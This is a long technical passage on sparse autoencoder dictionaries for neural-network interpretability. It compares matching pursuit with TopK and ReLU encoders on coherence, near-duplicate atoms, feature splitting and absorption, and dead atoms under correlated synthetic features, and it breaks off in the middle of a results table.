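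Matching pursuit starts with a residual $r$, which is the whole input minus the learned offset, and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the inner product of every atom with the residual and pick the atom with the highest.
2. Use that inner product as the atom's coefficient.
3. Subtract the atom, multiplied by its coefficient, from the residual.

In the example, matching pursuit picks the first atom with a coefficient of 1. Nothing remains, so the second atom's new score is 0 and the reconstruction is exact. The same would happen at any cosine below 1, so training on inputs like this one does not push the atoms apart.

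This example understates what one-pass encoders can do, because real ones learn their own weights and biases. For these two atoms alone, the weight vector $(D_1 - 0.9\,D_2)/0.19$ would give the first feature a score of 1 when the input is $D_1$ and 0 when it is $D_2$. But this vector has length 2.3, so it can also amplify interference from other active atoms. No linear encoder can separate all the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary this way, because the atoms are linearly dependent. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.95 would silence the second feature here, but not if the input were twice as long, because the feature's score would then be 1.8.

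### What subtraction guarantees

After each subtraction, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just used. Another atom with cosine *c* to that atom can score at most $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times the residual's length, which is 0.44 of that length for a cosine of 0.9 and 0.14 for a cosine of 0.99. Matching pursuit can still choose a near-duplicate next, but only if the near-duplicate's small distinct part fits the residual better than every other atom does.

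This guarantee covers only the most recently chosen atom. Subtracting a third atom can bring back a component along the first. Orthogonal Matching Pursuit avoids this by refitting all the coefficients at every step. *From Flat to Hierarchical*, the paper that introduced the matching pursuit SAE for large models, reports that even without this refitting, the residuals of trained SAEs were often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier choices.

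Each step also lowers the squared length of the residual by the square of the new coefficient, so extra steps can't make the reconstruction worse. The same paper tested this on DINOv2 by changing the number of active features after training. The matching pursuit SAE's error kept falling as the number grew. TopK SAEs could get worse when they used more features than in training, as one would expect if the extra atoms overlapped with those already in use.

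Matching pursuit is slower than TopK because it needs a separate pass over the dictionary for each active feature. With 12,288 atoms and 128 active features, Choi and colleagues measured 31 microseconds per token for matching pursuit and 0.37 for TopK. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) proposes an iterative encoder that keeps up to *k* features after every update, so the number of steps doesn't have to grow with *k*.

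### Similarity in the whole dictionary and among the atoms in use

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared matching pursuit with four one-pass designs on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained the SAEs on the images instead of a network's activations, with 1,000 atoms and about 10 active per image. They computed cumulative coherence, the largest total similarity between one atom and *r* others, both for the whole dictionary and for only the atoms that the SAE selected for an image.

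Matching pursuit's dictionary was more coherent than those of the one-pass designs, but the atoms it selected for an image were less coherent than the ones they selected. By both measures, ReLU was the most coherent of the one-pass designs and TopK the least. ReLU was also more coherent than TopK in the DINOv2 dictionaries of Fel and colleagues, though their JumpReLU dictionary was less coherent than either.

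ReLU scored highest, possibly because most of its frequently used atoms looked like whole digits, while the other designs' looked like pen strokes. Whole digits cover many of the same pixels, so they are probably more similar to one another than short strokes are.

Matching pursuit's most frequently used atoms were pen strokes, but those with the highest average coefficients resembled clean, complete digits. It tended to select the digit-like atoms first and then correct the shape with strokes. Several similar digit shapes could therefore serve as alternative starting points, with only one used at a time. This would explain both results, though Costa and colleagues don't show that the digit-like atoms make the dictionary coherent.

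*From Flat to Hierarchical* found the same reversal on the activations of four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT), using dictionaries with 25 atoms per dimension trained for 50 epochs on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. (A sentence in the appendix of *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* states the vision result backwards, but the paper's figure caption agrees with the version here.) The reversal also appeared in a small language model trained on simple children's stories, where the SAEs had four atoms per dimension and about 100 active features. Both papers plot cumulative coherence without printing the values, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

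In SAEs with five active features, histograms of the inner products between atoms had a sharp peak at zero for the standard SAEs. The matching pursuit histograms were broader, with a substantial share of pairs well away from zero, so the coherence of these dictionaries involves more than a few extreme pairs. Part of the difference between the histograms could come from the atoms' lengths. Training kept the lengths from exceeding 1 but allowed shorter atoms, which have small inner products whatever their direction.

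A drop in coherence from the dictionary to the selected atoms is not informative by itself, because coherence is a maximum over pairs and a small selection has fewer pairs. A random dictionary of 19,200 atoms in 768 dimensions should have a coherence of about 0.21, and five atoms drawn from it at random about 0.07. The change in ranking between designs is better evidence because it compares selections of similar size, but it doesn't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the dictionary. Running matching pursuit on a dictionary trained with TopK would show how much of the low coherence comes from the selection rule alone.

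### Which coherence measures interference

Whether similar atoms interfere depends on their coefficients. The squared length of a reconstruction, leaving out the offset, is

$$\lVert Dz\rVert_2^2 = \sum_i z_i^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} z_i z_j \,\langle D_i, D_j\rangle$$

The second sum measures how much the atoms reinforce or cancel one another, and a pair adds to it only if both coefficients are non-zero. Two atoms with cosine 0.9 raise the dictionary's coherence to at least 0.9, but they add nothing to the sum if they are never active together. A dictionary with a coherence of 0.1 can still have severe interference. If 80 active atoms have equal coefficients and every pair has cosine 0.1, the second sum is 7.9 times the first.

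Interference within a reconstruction therefore depends on the coherence of the selected atoms. Even cumulative coherence is only a rough guide, because it ignores the coefficients and takes absolute values of the inner products, so it can't distinguish reinforcement from cancellation. Dividing the second sum by the first would measure the net effect directly.

The coherence of the whole dictionary still matters because it limits how reliably an encoder can choose between similar atoms. If the input is $D_1$ plus some noise, matching pursuit picks $D_2$ instead when the noise shifts the input past the midpoint between them. The smallest noise that can do this has length $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$, which is 0.22 for a cosine of 0.9 and 0.07 for a cosine of 0.99. Subtraction doesn't help, since the mistake happens at the first choice.

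Such mistakes could explain a result from Choi and colleagues. Matching pursuit had a higher stability score than TopK (0.82 against 0.73), but the coefficients of its matched features were less correlated across inputs (0.49 on average, against 0.69). If a dictionary contains several interchangeable atoms, slight differences between runs could determine which one the encoder uses on a given input.

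Poor feature matching doesn't seem to explain the low correlation. In the largest CLIP dictionaries, the correlation was 0.28 when Choi and colleagues matched features by direction and 0.29 when they matched them by the images that activated them. A difference between training and testing might explain some of the low correlation. They trained the matching pursuit SAEs with 10 or 32 steps, but at test time they continued until they reached the target number of active features, which was as high as 128. Many of the coefficients therefore came from steps not used in training.

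### Effective rank of the co-activation matrix

*From Flat to Hierarchical* also measures how varied the combinations of active features are, by computing effective rank from the eigenvalues of the co-activation matrix $Z^\top Z$. Here *Z* is a table of coefficients with one row per input and one column per feature, so each entry of $Z^\top Z$ is the product of two features' coefficients summed over all inputs. Two features that always have equal coefficients share one non-zero eigenvalue, while two equally strong features that are never active together have one each.

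On the vision models, the effective rank grew steadily with the number of active features for matching pursuit but levelled off for standard SAEs. The paper interprets this as evidence that matching pursuit discovers more of the structure in the representation, and rejects greater capacity as the sole explanation.

However, duplicates can also raise this effective rank. Suppose one feature is active alone, with coefficient 1, on 1,000 inputs. The matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 1,000, and its effective rank is 1. If two copies with identical atoms replace the feature, each active on a different half of the inputs, the matrix has two eigenvalues of 500 and its effective rank is 2, although the dictionary can't represent anything new. If the copies were instead both active on every input, with coefficients of 0.5 each, the effective rank would remain 1.

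A rising effective rank is particularly ambiguous for matching pursuit, which makes near-duplicate atoms unlikely to be active together. It could mean that the SAE uses more varied concepts, or that it switches between near-duplicates of the same ones. Adding together the coefficients of very similar atoms before computing the matrix would help to distinguish these cases.

The language model results were less favourable, even on the paper's own interpretation. The effective rank for matching pursuit rose to a peak as the number of active features increased, then fell, which the paper attributes to redundancy. For ReLU, it fell steadily and then levelled off. For TopK, it fell slowly, then dropped sharply once the SAE used more features than in training.

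### Hierarchical data with known concepts

To check dictionaries against known concepts, *From Flat to Hierarchical* adapts a synthetic test from Bussmann and colleagues, with 20 concepts in 20 dimensions arranged in a two-level tree. There are 11 parents, three of which have three children each. Every input contains one parent and, 36% of the time, one of its children. Parents are always perpendicular to children, but the test varies the similarity among concepts on the same branch from 0 to 0.9. (The 11 parents count as one branch.)

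When all 20 concepts were perpendicular, matching pursuit recovered them and their coefficients exactly. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs instead learned atoms for the children that also pointed partly towards the parents, an error called feature absorption. An atom halfway between a child and its parent has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent, and two such atoms for siblings have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. One-pass encoders can therefore make atoms similar even when the true concepts are perpendicular, so matching pursuit doesn't always produce the more coherent dictionary.

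Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided absorption, but they gave siblings negative cosine similarities. Matching pursuit again recovered everything at a true similarity of 0.3, but it only partly recovered the similarities at 0.6.

At 0.9, the highest similarity tested, every design struggled. Matching pursuit kept parents and children apart but no longer reproduced the similarity between siblings, while the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs still captured some of it. This failure, on the one test with a known answer, is a reason to doubt that a coherent matching pursuit dictionary accurately represents concepts that lie close together.

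The conditions also suited matching pursuit. The data had no noise. The encoder could keep adding atoms until the residual's length fell below 0.05 or the set of active atoms stopped changing, whereas the other SAEs had a target of 1.36 active features on average.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong coefficients

Matching pursuit handles an input made of one atom well, but it can assign the wrong coefficients when two similar concepts are present together. Let the input be $D_1 + D_2$, again with cosine 0.9. Both atoms score 1.9. If matching pursuit picks the first, it assigns it a coefficient of 1.9, and the second atom's score falls to 0.19. After two steps the coefficients are 1.9 and 0.19, but the true values are both 1. The reconstruction still accounts for 96% of the input's squared length, so the error alone gives little reason to suspect that the coefficients are wrong.

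*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found something similar in larger synthetic datasets with known features. As the overlap between the true features increased, most SAEs explained less variance. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more, but they matched the true features less well and detected less accurately when those features were active. The paper concludes that a more flexible encoder can exploit overlap to improve reconstruction without learning the underlying features.

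Tests on language models also show that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful features. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), citing work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, reports that matching pursuit improves reconstruction in these models but has not improved feature absorption or sparse probing. Sparse probing measures how well a few features can identify a given concept. On the synthetic tree, by contrast, matching pursuit avoided absorption at low similarity.

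Choi and colleagues ran sparse probing on their largest dictionaries, with about 128 active features. They scored the language models by the area under the ROC curve on 113 tasks, and the vision models by the area under the precision-recall curve on six datasets. Higher is better for both, but the two scales aren't comparable.

| Model | Matching pursuit, best feature | TopK, best feature | Matching pursuit, best five | TopK, best five |
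|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

If near-duplicates split each concept among interchangeable atoms, the single best feature should detect the concept on only some of the relevant inputs. The language results fit this account, but if only a few copies split each concept, using five features might have closed the gap with TopK, and it didn't. On the vision models, matching pursuit did slightly better than TopK with one feature and with five, so its near-duplicates don't seem to have made concepts harder to find there.

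Neither paper on matching pursuit SAEs examines whether nearly parallel atoms have different meanings. Such atoms could represent related but distinct concepts, such as two breeds of dog. They could also divide a continuous range of activations into small steps that have no particular meaning individually. Both kinds of atom would improve reconstruction. If the input is $D_1$ and the only available atom has cosine 0.9 with it, the best coefficient leaves 19% of the squared length unexplained. Adding $D_1$ to the dictionary would remove this error without increasing the number of active features.

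On MNIST, matching pursuit's reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the one-pass designs levelled off. Either new concepts or ever finer steps between existing atoms would produce this improvement.

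## What pairs of nearly parallel atoms do

Two nearly parallel atoms may duplicate each other, or they may mark a distinction that the network uses. Their cosine similarity can't settle which. That depends on when each feature is active and how its atom affects the network's output. A close pair could be any of the following:

| Relationship | When the features are active | Effect of the atoms on the network |
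|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | On the same inputs | The same |
| Shards of one direction | In different contexts | The same |
| A general concept and a specific one | The specific feature alongside the general one, or in its place | Partly shared |
| Neighbours in a continuous family | On neighbouring values, perhaps with some overlap | Slightly different |
| Opposites | Usually on different inputs | Opposed |

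Opposite atoms, such as the left and right atoms in the DINOv2 dictionary, count as close only if the researcher uses absolute cosines. Of the five relationships, only duplication is clearly wasteful.

### Splitting and absorption

Pairs of general and specific features often come from feature splitting. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrower features may replace one feature of the smaller dictionary. For example, a feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry. Zhang and Wang trace the idea of splitting to Bricken and colleagues (2023). Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting further in *A is for Absorption* and identified a related failure they named feature absorption. In absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some inputs where its concept is present, because a more specific feature represents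 the concept there instead.

Chanin and colleagues attribute absorption to the pressure for sparsity. Every text about algebra is also about mathematics, so separate atoms for the two concepts would need two active features. If the algebra atom also points partly towards mathematics, one active feature is enough. But the mathematics feature then doesn't activate on texts about algebra, and a researcher who used it to find mathematical texts would unknowingly miss them.

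An absorbing atom halfway between a child concept and its parent has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent's atom, just above 0.7, a common threshold for near-duplicates. The pair then counts as redundant even though one atom carries a concept the other lacks.

Chanin and colleagues measured splitting using the first letter of a word, a concept with known answers. They trained classifiers to detect each letter from only a few SAE features, and counted a split when adding another feature sharply improved accuracy. In Gemma Scope SAEs, a second feature helped noticeably with the letter L but hardly at all with N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption was more common in wider or sparser ones. A wide dictionary can therefore gain close pairs that are not duplicates.

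### What the encoders can reveal

Although sparsity can favour merging features with the same encoder, Zhang and Wang point out that the training loss doesn't directly penalize features that have different encoders but share a direction.

Even when the encoders are the same, merging two atoms in the ReLU design reduces the penalty less as the atoms become more similar. Suppose two features always have equal coefficients and their atoms have cosine *c*. Before the merger, the penalty includes both coefficients. The merged atom, rescaled to length 1, needs a single coefficient $\sqrt{2+2c}$ times as large as each of the originals. Merging therefore reduces the pair's penalty by 29% when the atoms are perpendicular, 8% at a cosine of 0.7, 2.5% at 0.9 and nothing at 1.

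The merger argument also leaves out the encoder biases. If two features have identical encoder weights but different biases, the one with the lower bias is active on only some of the inputs that activate the other.

Dissimilar encoders are hard to interpret too. They might mean that two features write one concept in different contexts, as Zhang and Wang suggest. But they could also arise because an encoder has to separate two concepts whose directions really are close. If two atoms have cosine *c*, the two weight vectors in their plane that each respond to one atom and ignore the other have cosine −*c*. A perfect encoder for two distinct concepts with cosine 0.74 could therefore have weights with cosine −0.74.

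*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a pattern that fits this second explanation. The average cosine between a feature's encoder weights and its own atom was 0.57, and the cosine tended to be lower for features with a close neighbour. Encoder weights must rotate away from their own atom to avoid responding to a neighbouring one.

### Near-duplicates in more than 600 SAEs

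Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs of seven designs, trained on language models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They called a pair of atoms redundant if its signed cosine was at least 0.7.

One test of whether atoms with similar directions have similar meanings used a language model to describe each feature from the text that activated it most strongly, then measured how similar the descriptions were. Across 95,206 pairs from 136 SAEs, the similarity of the atoms had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the similarity of the descriptions. The relationship is loose but consistent, with a positive correlation in 130 of the 136 SAEs.

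This correlation is weaker support for treating close atoms as redundant than it may seem. The descriptions are based on the inputs that activate a feature, so they describe when it is active, not what its atom does to the network. The result shows that features with similar atoms tend to respond to related text, but perfect shards could respond to unrelated text and still have the same effect on the network.

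Near-duplicates were also more common among the features that contribute most to the SAE's activity. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance as its share of the sum of all coefficients on each input, averaged over inputs. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature, excluding features that were never active. The ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs. If these pairs are redundant, they affect explanations more than one would expect from their number, because dominant features make up a large share of the reconstructions.

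The number of pairs can be misleading, though. ReLU SAEs with 65,536 atoms, trained on a small language model of children's stories, had 148 near-duplicate pairs for every feature in the most dominant quarter. Only 29% of the features in that quarter had any near-duplicate there, which implies that those 29% had about a thousand each on average. They seem to form a few huge clusters, which a strong shared component could produce without any feature being a copy of another.

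Dead atoms also inflate the counts. Before filtering, they appeared in about half of the redundant pairs in JumpReLU SAEs but in fewer than 1% of those in Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Zhang and Wang suggest that dead atoms stay near their random starting directions and match one another by chance. Chance matches are unlikely if the starting directions were independent, because random atoms in hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7. More likely, the starting directions were related or training moved the atoms together.

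The dominant features were also slightly harder to explain. Given a feature's description, a language model had to rank three examples by how strongly they activated the feature. It got the full order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. This difference may not hold for larger models, since in SAEs for three larger Qwen3 models, the dominant quarter did worse in only 42% to 50% of cases. Zhang and Wang didn't repeat the redundancy measurements on these models.

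### When close pairs are active

Zhang and Wang also compared the positions in text where the two features of a pair were active. They sorted pairs into four patterns:

- The features are active at nearly the same positions if each is active at 80% or more of the other's.
- One feature is nested in the other if at least 80% of its positions are also the other's, while no more than 60% of the other's positions are also its own.
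- They are largely separate if they share at most 10% of the positions where either is active, and at most 20% of each feature's own.
- Every other pair partly overlaps.

As controls, they used pairs with a cosine below 0.3 whose features were active about as often. The percentages are averages over SAEs:

| Pattern | Cosine of at least 0.7 | Cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same positions | 29.9% | 2.1% |
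| Nested | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Largely separate | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| Partly overlapping | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Almost a third of the close pairs were active at nearly the same positions, so sparsity hadn't eliminated features that respond to the same inputs. These pairs are the best candidates for true duplicates, but the two features in a pair may still differ in how strongly they respond, or in the part of each atom that is perpendicular to the other.

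Largely separate activity was much more common among the dissimilar pairs, as expected, because most features are rarely active and two unrelated ones will seldom be active together. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that separate activity is poor evidence of sharding on its own. When they also required clearly different encoders, only 2.6% to 3.8% of redundant pairs qualified, depending on how many features were active per input. Even this stricter test can't rule out that a pair represents two distinct but similar concepts, because such concepts may also need different encoders.

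Zhang and Wang associate nested activity with absorption, but complete absorption would produce separate activity. If the algebra feature fully takes over from the mathematics feature, the two are never active together. The 21.5% may therefore include absorbed features, and the 15.3% may be mostly general and specific features that work as intended.

For the close pairs with largely separate activity, Zhang and Wang gave a language model examples of the text that activated each feature. In both of two passes, it judged 15.8% of the pairs to be distinct subclasses of a common category, but it did not have enough evidence to judge about half. In a smaller matched comparison, the figures were 13.3% for close pairs and 3.3% for dissimilar ones. One pair, with a cosine of 0.76, separated "they" from "he" and "she", and another, with a cosine of 0.79, separated "is" from "was".

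Close neighbours needn't be active together in TopK SAEs either. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 atoms on the small language model Pythia-70M. They found almost no near-duplicates, so a feature's nearest neighbour was usually only moderately similar to it. The median correlation between a feature's activity and its nearest neighbour's was at most 0.03.

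Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions tended to be more stable across random seeds. They measured crowding by a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was the more crowded 82% of the time. They had expected crowded features to be less stable, because training could rotate a group of similar atoms without much effect on the loss.

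Matched features were active on the same text, with a median correlation of 0.90, and the agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. Features in those regions therefore probably don't look stable just because they matched an arbitrary neighbour in the other dictionary. Training seems to find the same fine distinctions repeatedly, at least when every run uses the data in the same order, as these did. Lim and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses those distinctions.

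### The determiner pair

Zhang and Wang examined in detail one possible case of sharding, a pair of features in a TopK SAE with 65,536 atoms trained on Pythia-160M. One feature is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "its" and "whose". Their atoms have a cosine of 0.74 and their encoder weights a cosine of 0.21. In a sample of held-out text, the first feature was active at 316 positions and the second at 57. Both were active at only 7 positions, 2% of those where either was.

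Zhang and Wang added each atom to the model's activations at the end of 18 short prompts, such as "His ultimate", where neither atom was naturally active. They scaled each atom to 5% of the length of a typical activation. The first atom raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word by 0.56 on average and the second by 0.61, and the changes followed a similar pattern across prompts. On average, the two atoms raised the score by 0.47 more than control atoms that pointed in other directions but were active about as often.

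This experiment shows that the two atoms share an effect, but it doesn't show that they are interchangeable. Two directions with a cosine of 0.74 have a large common component, so their effects should be somewhat similar. Zhang and Wang also chose "aim" after exploring the model's responses, and they measured only that word. Articles and possessives both come before nouns, so the common component might signal that a noun is coming. A harder test would measure words that are more likely after one kind of determiner than after the other.

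### Waste or useful distinction

Shards are easiest to call wasteful when their atoms are exactly parallel. Later layers then receive the same direction whichever feature is active, so the direction doesn't indicate the context. A researcher could add the two coefficients and treat the pair as one feature without changing any reconstruction. The two existing encoders would stay in place, which helps because a single linear encoder might not recognize both contexts.

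At a cosine of 0.7, the case is much weaker. About half of each atom's squared length is then perpendicular to the other atom (45% for the determiner pair). The perpendicular part might be noise, or it might encode, for later layers, whether the determiner was an article or a possessive. A merged feature would indicate that a determiner had appeared, but not which kind.

One feature in the pair responds to "they" and the other to "he" and "she". Plural and singular subjects need different verb forms, so this distinction helps a language model predict the verb. Treating the two features as fragments of a single pronoun concept would mistake a useful grammatical distinction for redundancy. When a pair is only slightly above the threshold, anyone who wants to merge its features should have to show that they are redundant.

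### Adding and swapping features

Another way to test a close pair is to change the dictionary and measure the effect on reconstruction. Choi and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their dictionaries, but did so to correct the stability scores. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested reconstruction by moving features between two ReLU SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, one with 768 features and one with 1,536.

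They added each feature of the larger SAE to the smaller one, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error:

| Highest cosine with an atom in the smaller SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Most of the close features made the error worse. Bussmann and Leask explain that the smaller SAE already represented the information in these features, so adding them made the reconstruction overshoot in their directions. A TopK encoder has the same problem when two nearly parallel atoms are both active.

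But about a third of the close features reduced the error, so they supplied something the smaller SAE was missing. A cosine above 0.7 is therefore a useful but unreliable sign that a feature adds nothing new. The test is also limited because features from different SAEs haven't trained together. Within a single SAE, training can adjust two close features so that together they don't overshoot, and removing either one might then increase the error.

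Bussmann and Leask also replaced features of the smaller SAE with the similar features from the larger one. Most of these swaps increased the reconstruction error but reduced the number of active features. The narrower features therefore worked poorly when added alongside the general feature but could replace it to give a sparser representation, as one would expect from feature splitting.

### Continuous families

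Close atoms can also come from concepts that vary gradually or form a ring. In the discussion below their post, Bussmann and Leask report that their SAE with 768 features had one feature for weekdays, while an SAE with 49,152 features had separate ones for individual days. The smaller SAE's weekday atom lay close to the average of the larger SAE's atoms for the days.

As a simple model of such a family, suppose that the seven day atoms each have a cosine of 0.9 with a common direction, and that their remaining components point in seven evenly spaced directions around a circle, in weekday order. Atoms for consecutive days then have a cosine of 0.93, those for days two apart 0.77 and those for days three apart 0.64. At a threshold of 0.7, the Monday atom would count as a near-duplicate of the atoms for Tuesday, Wednesday, Saturday and Sunday. Fourteen of the 21 pairs would count as redundant,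 even though each atom represents a different day.

A continuous concept, such as the angle of a line in an image, has no natural number of atoms. Suppose the corresponding directions form a circle around the origin and the SAE uses one atom at a time. To leave at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the squared length unexplained, neighbouring atoms must have a cosine of at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. An error of at most 5% therefore requires a cosine of at least 0.9, which takes 14 atoms to cover the circle. Halving the allowed error raises the required cosine to 0.95. The SAE would learn near-duplicates because they improve reconstruction, although the boundaries between them would be arbitrary.

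With two active atoms, the SAE could describe any direction between two neighbours exactly, and it would need far fewer atoms. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post suggested checking how often the features from a split are active together. If they often are, they probably work as coordinates for a range of values. If they seldom are, they are more likely to be alternatives, such as the days of the week. But arbitrary steps along a continuum would also seldom be active together, so a researcher would still need to check whether the activations form separate clusters or fill the space between the atoms.

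### Checking a suspicious pair

Since each kind of evidence is ambiguous alone, it makes sense to combine several checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Encoder similarity.** This needs only the SAE's weights, including its biases or thresholds. Very similar encoders point to duplicates or a nested pair. Dissimilar encoders leave shards, split features and distinct concepts all possible.
2. **Joint firing.** The researcher runs the SAE on a large sample of data and compares both when the features are active and how strongly. Nearly identical activity suggests duplicates, and nested activity suggests a general and a specific concept. Separate activity means little until compared with that of dissimilar features that are active equally often.
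3. **Effect of intervention.** Adding each atom to the same activations, at the same length, shows whether the network responds alike. The comparison should cover the whole output and not just one word. Adding the difference between the two atoms is more revealing still, because it cancels their common component. If that changes the output in a way that matches the features' contexts, the network uses the distinction.
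4. **Loss after merging.** The researcher replaces both atoms with one that points midway between them, refits its coefficient, and measures the effect on inputs where either feature was active. If the two features are active separately, the merger loses a share $(1-c)/2$ of the squared length that each contributed. This is 13% for the determiner pair, 5% at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.5% at 0.99.

The network should also be run on the merged SAE's reconstructions to test whether its predictions get worse, because a small reconstruction error can remove a distinction the network uses, while a larger one may not affect its output. Merging pairs of dissimilar features that are active equally often would give a baseline for the expected damage.

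## When the true features lie close together: dead atoms and unstable dictionaries

A learned dictionary can be more or less coherent than the features that generated the data. It can contain near-parallel atoms when the true features are far apart, and well-separated atoms when they are close. Nobody can measure the true features of a real network, so only synthetic data lets a researcher set their similarity and see how that affects the dictionary an SAE learns.

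Most synthetic tests use true features that are far apart. Choi and colleagues used random features that are nearly perpendicular, which they note is a common assumption in theoretical work on sparse coding. Tests with closer features have produced dead atoms and atoms that come out differently in every training run.

### A component shared by every feature

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod built each true atom from a random direction of its own, with weight $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, and a random direction *v* shared by all the atoms, with weight $\sqrt{\rho}$, as in the earlier example about stable rank. Once the atoms are scaled to length 1, the cosine between any two is roughly $\rho$. There were 1,024 true atoms in 256 dimensions, and each activation was a sum of 16 of them with coefficients between 1 and 3. At $\rho = 0.9$, the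 true dictionary has a stable rank of only about 1.1, because nine tenths of its squared length lies along *v*, but its effective rank is still about 160.

At $\rho = 0$, every design reconstructed the data about equally well, though TopK had some dead atoms. At $\rho = 0.9$, Chaudhry and colleagues compared TopK with their own design, an adaptive elastic net SAE:

| Active features | Design | Dead atoms | Variance explained |
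|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TopK | 97.7% | 47% |
| 16 | Adaptive elastic net | 40.9% | 51% |
| 32 | TopK | 96.5% | 55% |
| 32 | Adaptive elastic net | 41.0% | 67% |

Only TopK lost over 95% of the dictionary. The ordinary ReLU design failed differently, giving either dense or degenerate solutions depending on the penalty. TopK also ran without the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead atoms.

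Only about 24 TopK atoms were alive with 16 active features, and about 36 were alive with 32 active features. The same few atoms therefore described nearly every input, and they explained little beyond the shared direction *v*. Under the study's sampling rules, about 41% of the variance lies along *v* because the sum of the 16 coefficients varies between inputs. A single atom along *v* could explain that much.

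Chaudhry and colleagues don't report how closely the learned atoms matched the true ones, and the usual scores would be misleading here. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), which uses the same construction with $\rho$ up to 0.7, warns that one learned direction can resemble several true ones. At $\rho = 0.9$, an atom along *v* has a cosine of 0.95 with every true atom. The uniqueness score in *SynthSAEBench* would detect this, because it finds the best-matching true feature for each learned atom and divides the number of different features found by the number of atoms.

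### Similar features or a large mean

A large average activation may be a simpler explanation for the dead atoms than similarity between the features. All the coefficients are positive, so the contributions along *v* add up instead of cancelling. At $\rho = 0.9$, the average activation accounts for about 99% of a typical activation's squared length.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a large activation mean can cause dead features independently of coherence. Identical SAEs had almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The paper traces the difference to activations that lie far from zero along some dimensions. This offset makes most features either always active or never active at initialisation. Training revives features whose scores are negative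 on every input only slowly, as the bias absorbs the mean.

TopK's 24 surviving atoms fit this account. The encoder that Chaudhry and colleagues describe doesn't subtract an offset from its input, and their decoder bias starts at zero, so nothing removes the mean early in training. An easy test would be to subtract the mean from the data before training. If most of the atoms then survived, close features would matter mainly because they create a large mean, and centring the data would be a better remedy than a new penalty.

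### Why an L1 penalty chooses unstably

Chaudhry and colleagues blame the L1 penalty, the term in the ReLU loss that sums the coefficients. If two identical atoms have coefficients that total 2, the penalty is the same whether the coefficients are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1.

If the atoms differ slightly, the best code is unique but very sensitive to the input. When two active atoms have cosine *c*, moving the input a small distance along $D_1 - D_2$ moves the best code $1/\sqrt{1-c}$ times as far, which is 3.2 times at a cosine of 0.9 and 10 times at 0.99. A one-pass encoder needs large weights to follow such rapid changes. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training instead pushes these features' scores below zero, where the ReLU passes no gradient, so the features stay dead. They prove that the best code becomes unstable, but not that training responds in this way.

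An elastic net adds a second penalty, $\lambda_2$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. For the identical atoms, the squares add up to 4 when the coefficients are 2 and 0, but only to 2 when both are 1, so the even split wins. For two atoms with cosine *c*, the sensitivity becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-c}}{1-c+2\lambda_2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}$$

Chaudhry and colleagues prove that the bound on the right holds for any dictionary and any number of active features. But their largest experiment used $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$, which makes the bound about 35. At a cosine of 0.9, a penalty this small lowers the sensitivity only from 3.162 to 3.156. The penalty matters for pairs with cosines above about 0.999, or for larger groups of active atoms that are almost linearly dependent.

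The adaptive part of the design may therefore have more effect. It gives each feature its own L1 weight, which falls as the feature's average coefficient rises. This formula penalizes the most active features least, although the paper claims that the weights revive rare features by penalizing the most active ones more. The paper also presents a theorem that the design finds exactly the real features, but the proof assumes that the running averages already converge to the coefficients of an ideal encoder that knows which features are real.

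TopK has no L1 penalty, so this mechanism can't directly explain its losses. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that similar atoms compete for the same few places and that TopK keeps choosing the same ones. That is plausible, but a large mean would have the same effect.

### Dead atoms on language models

Chaudhry and colleagues also trained both designs on two language models, with 4,096 atoms for Pythia-70M and 131,072 for Llama 3.1 8B:

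| Model | Active features (approx.) | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
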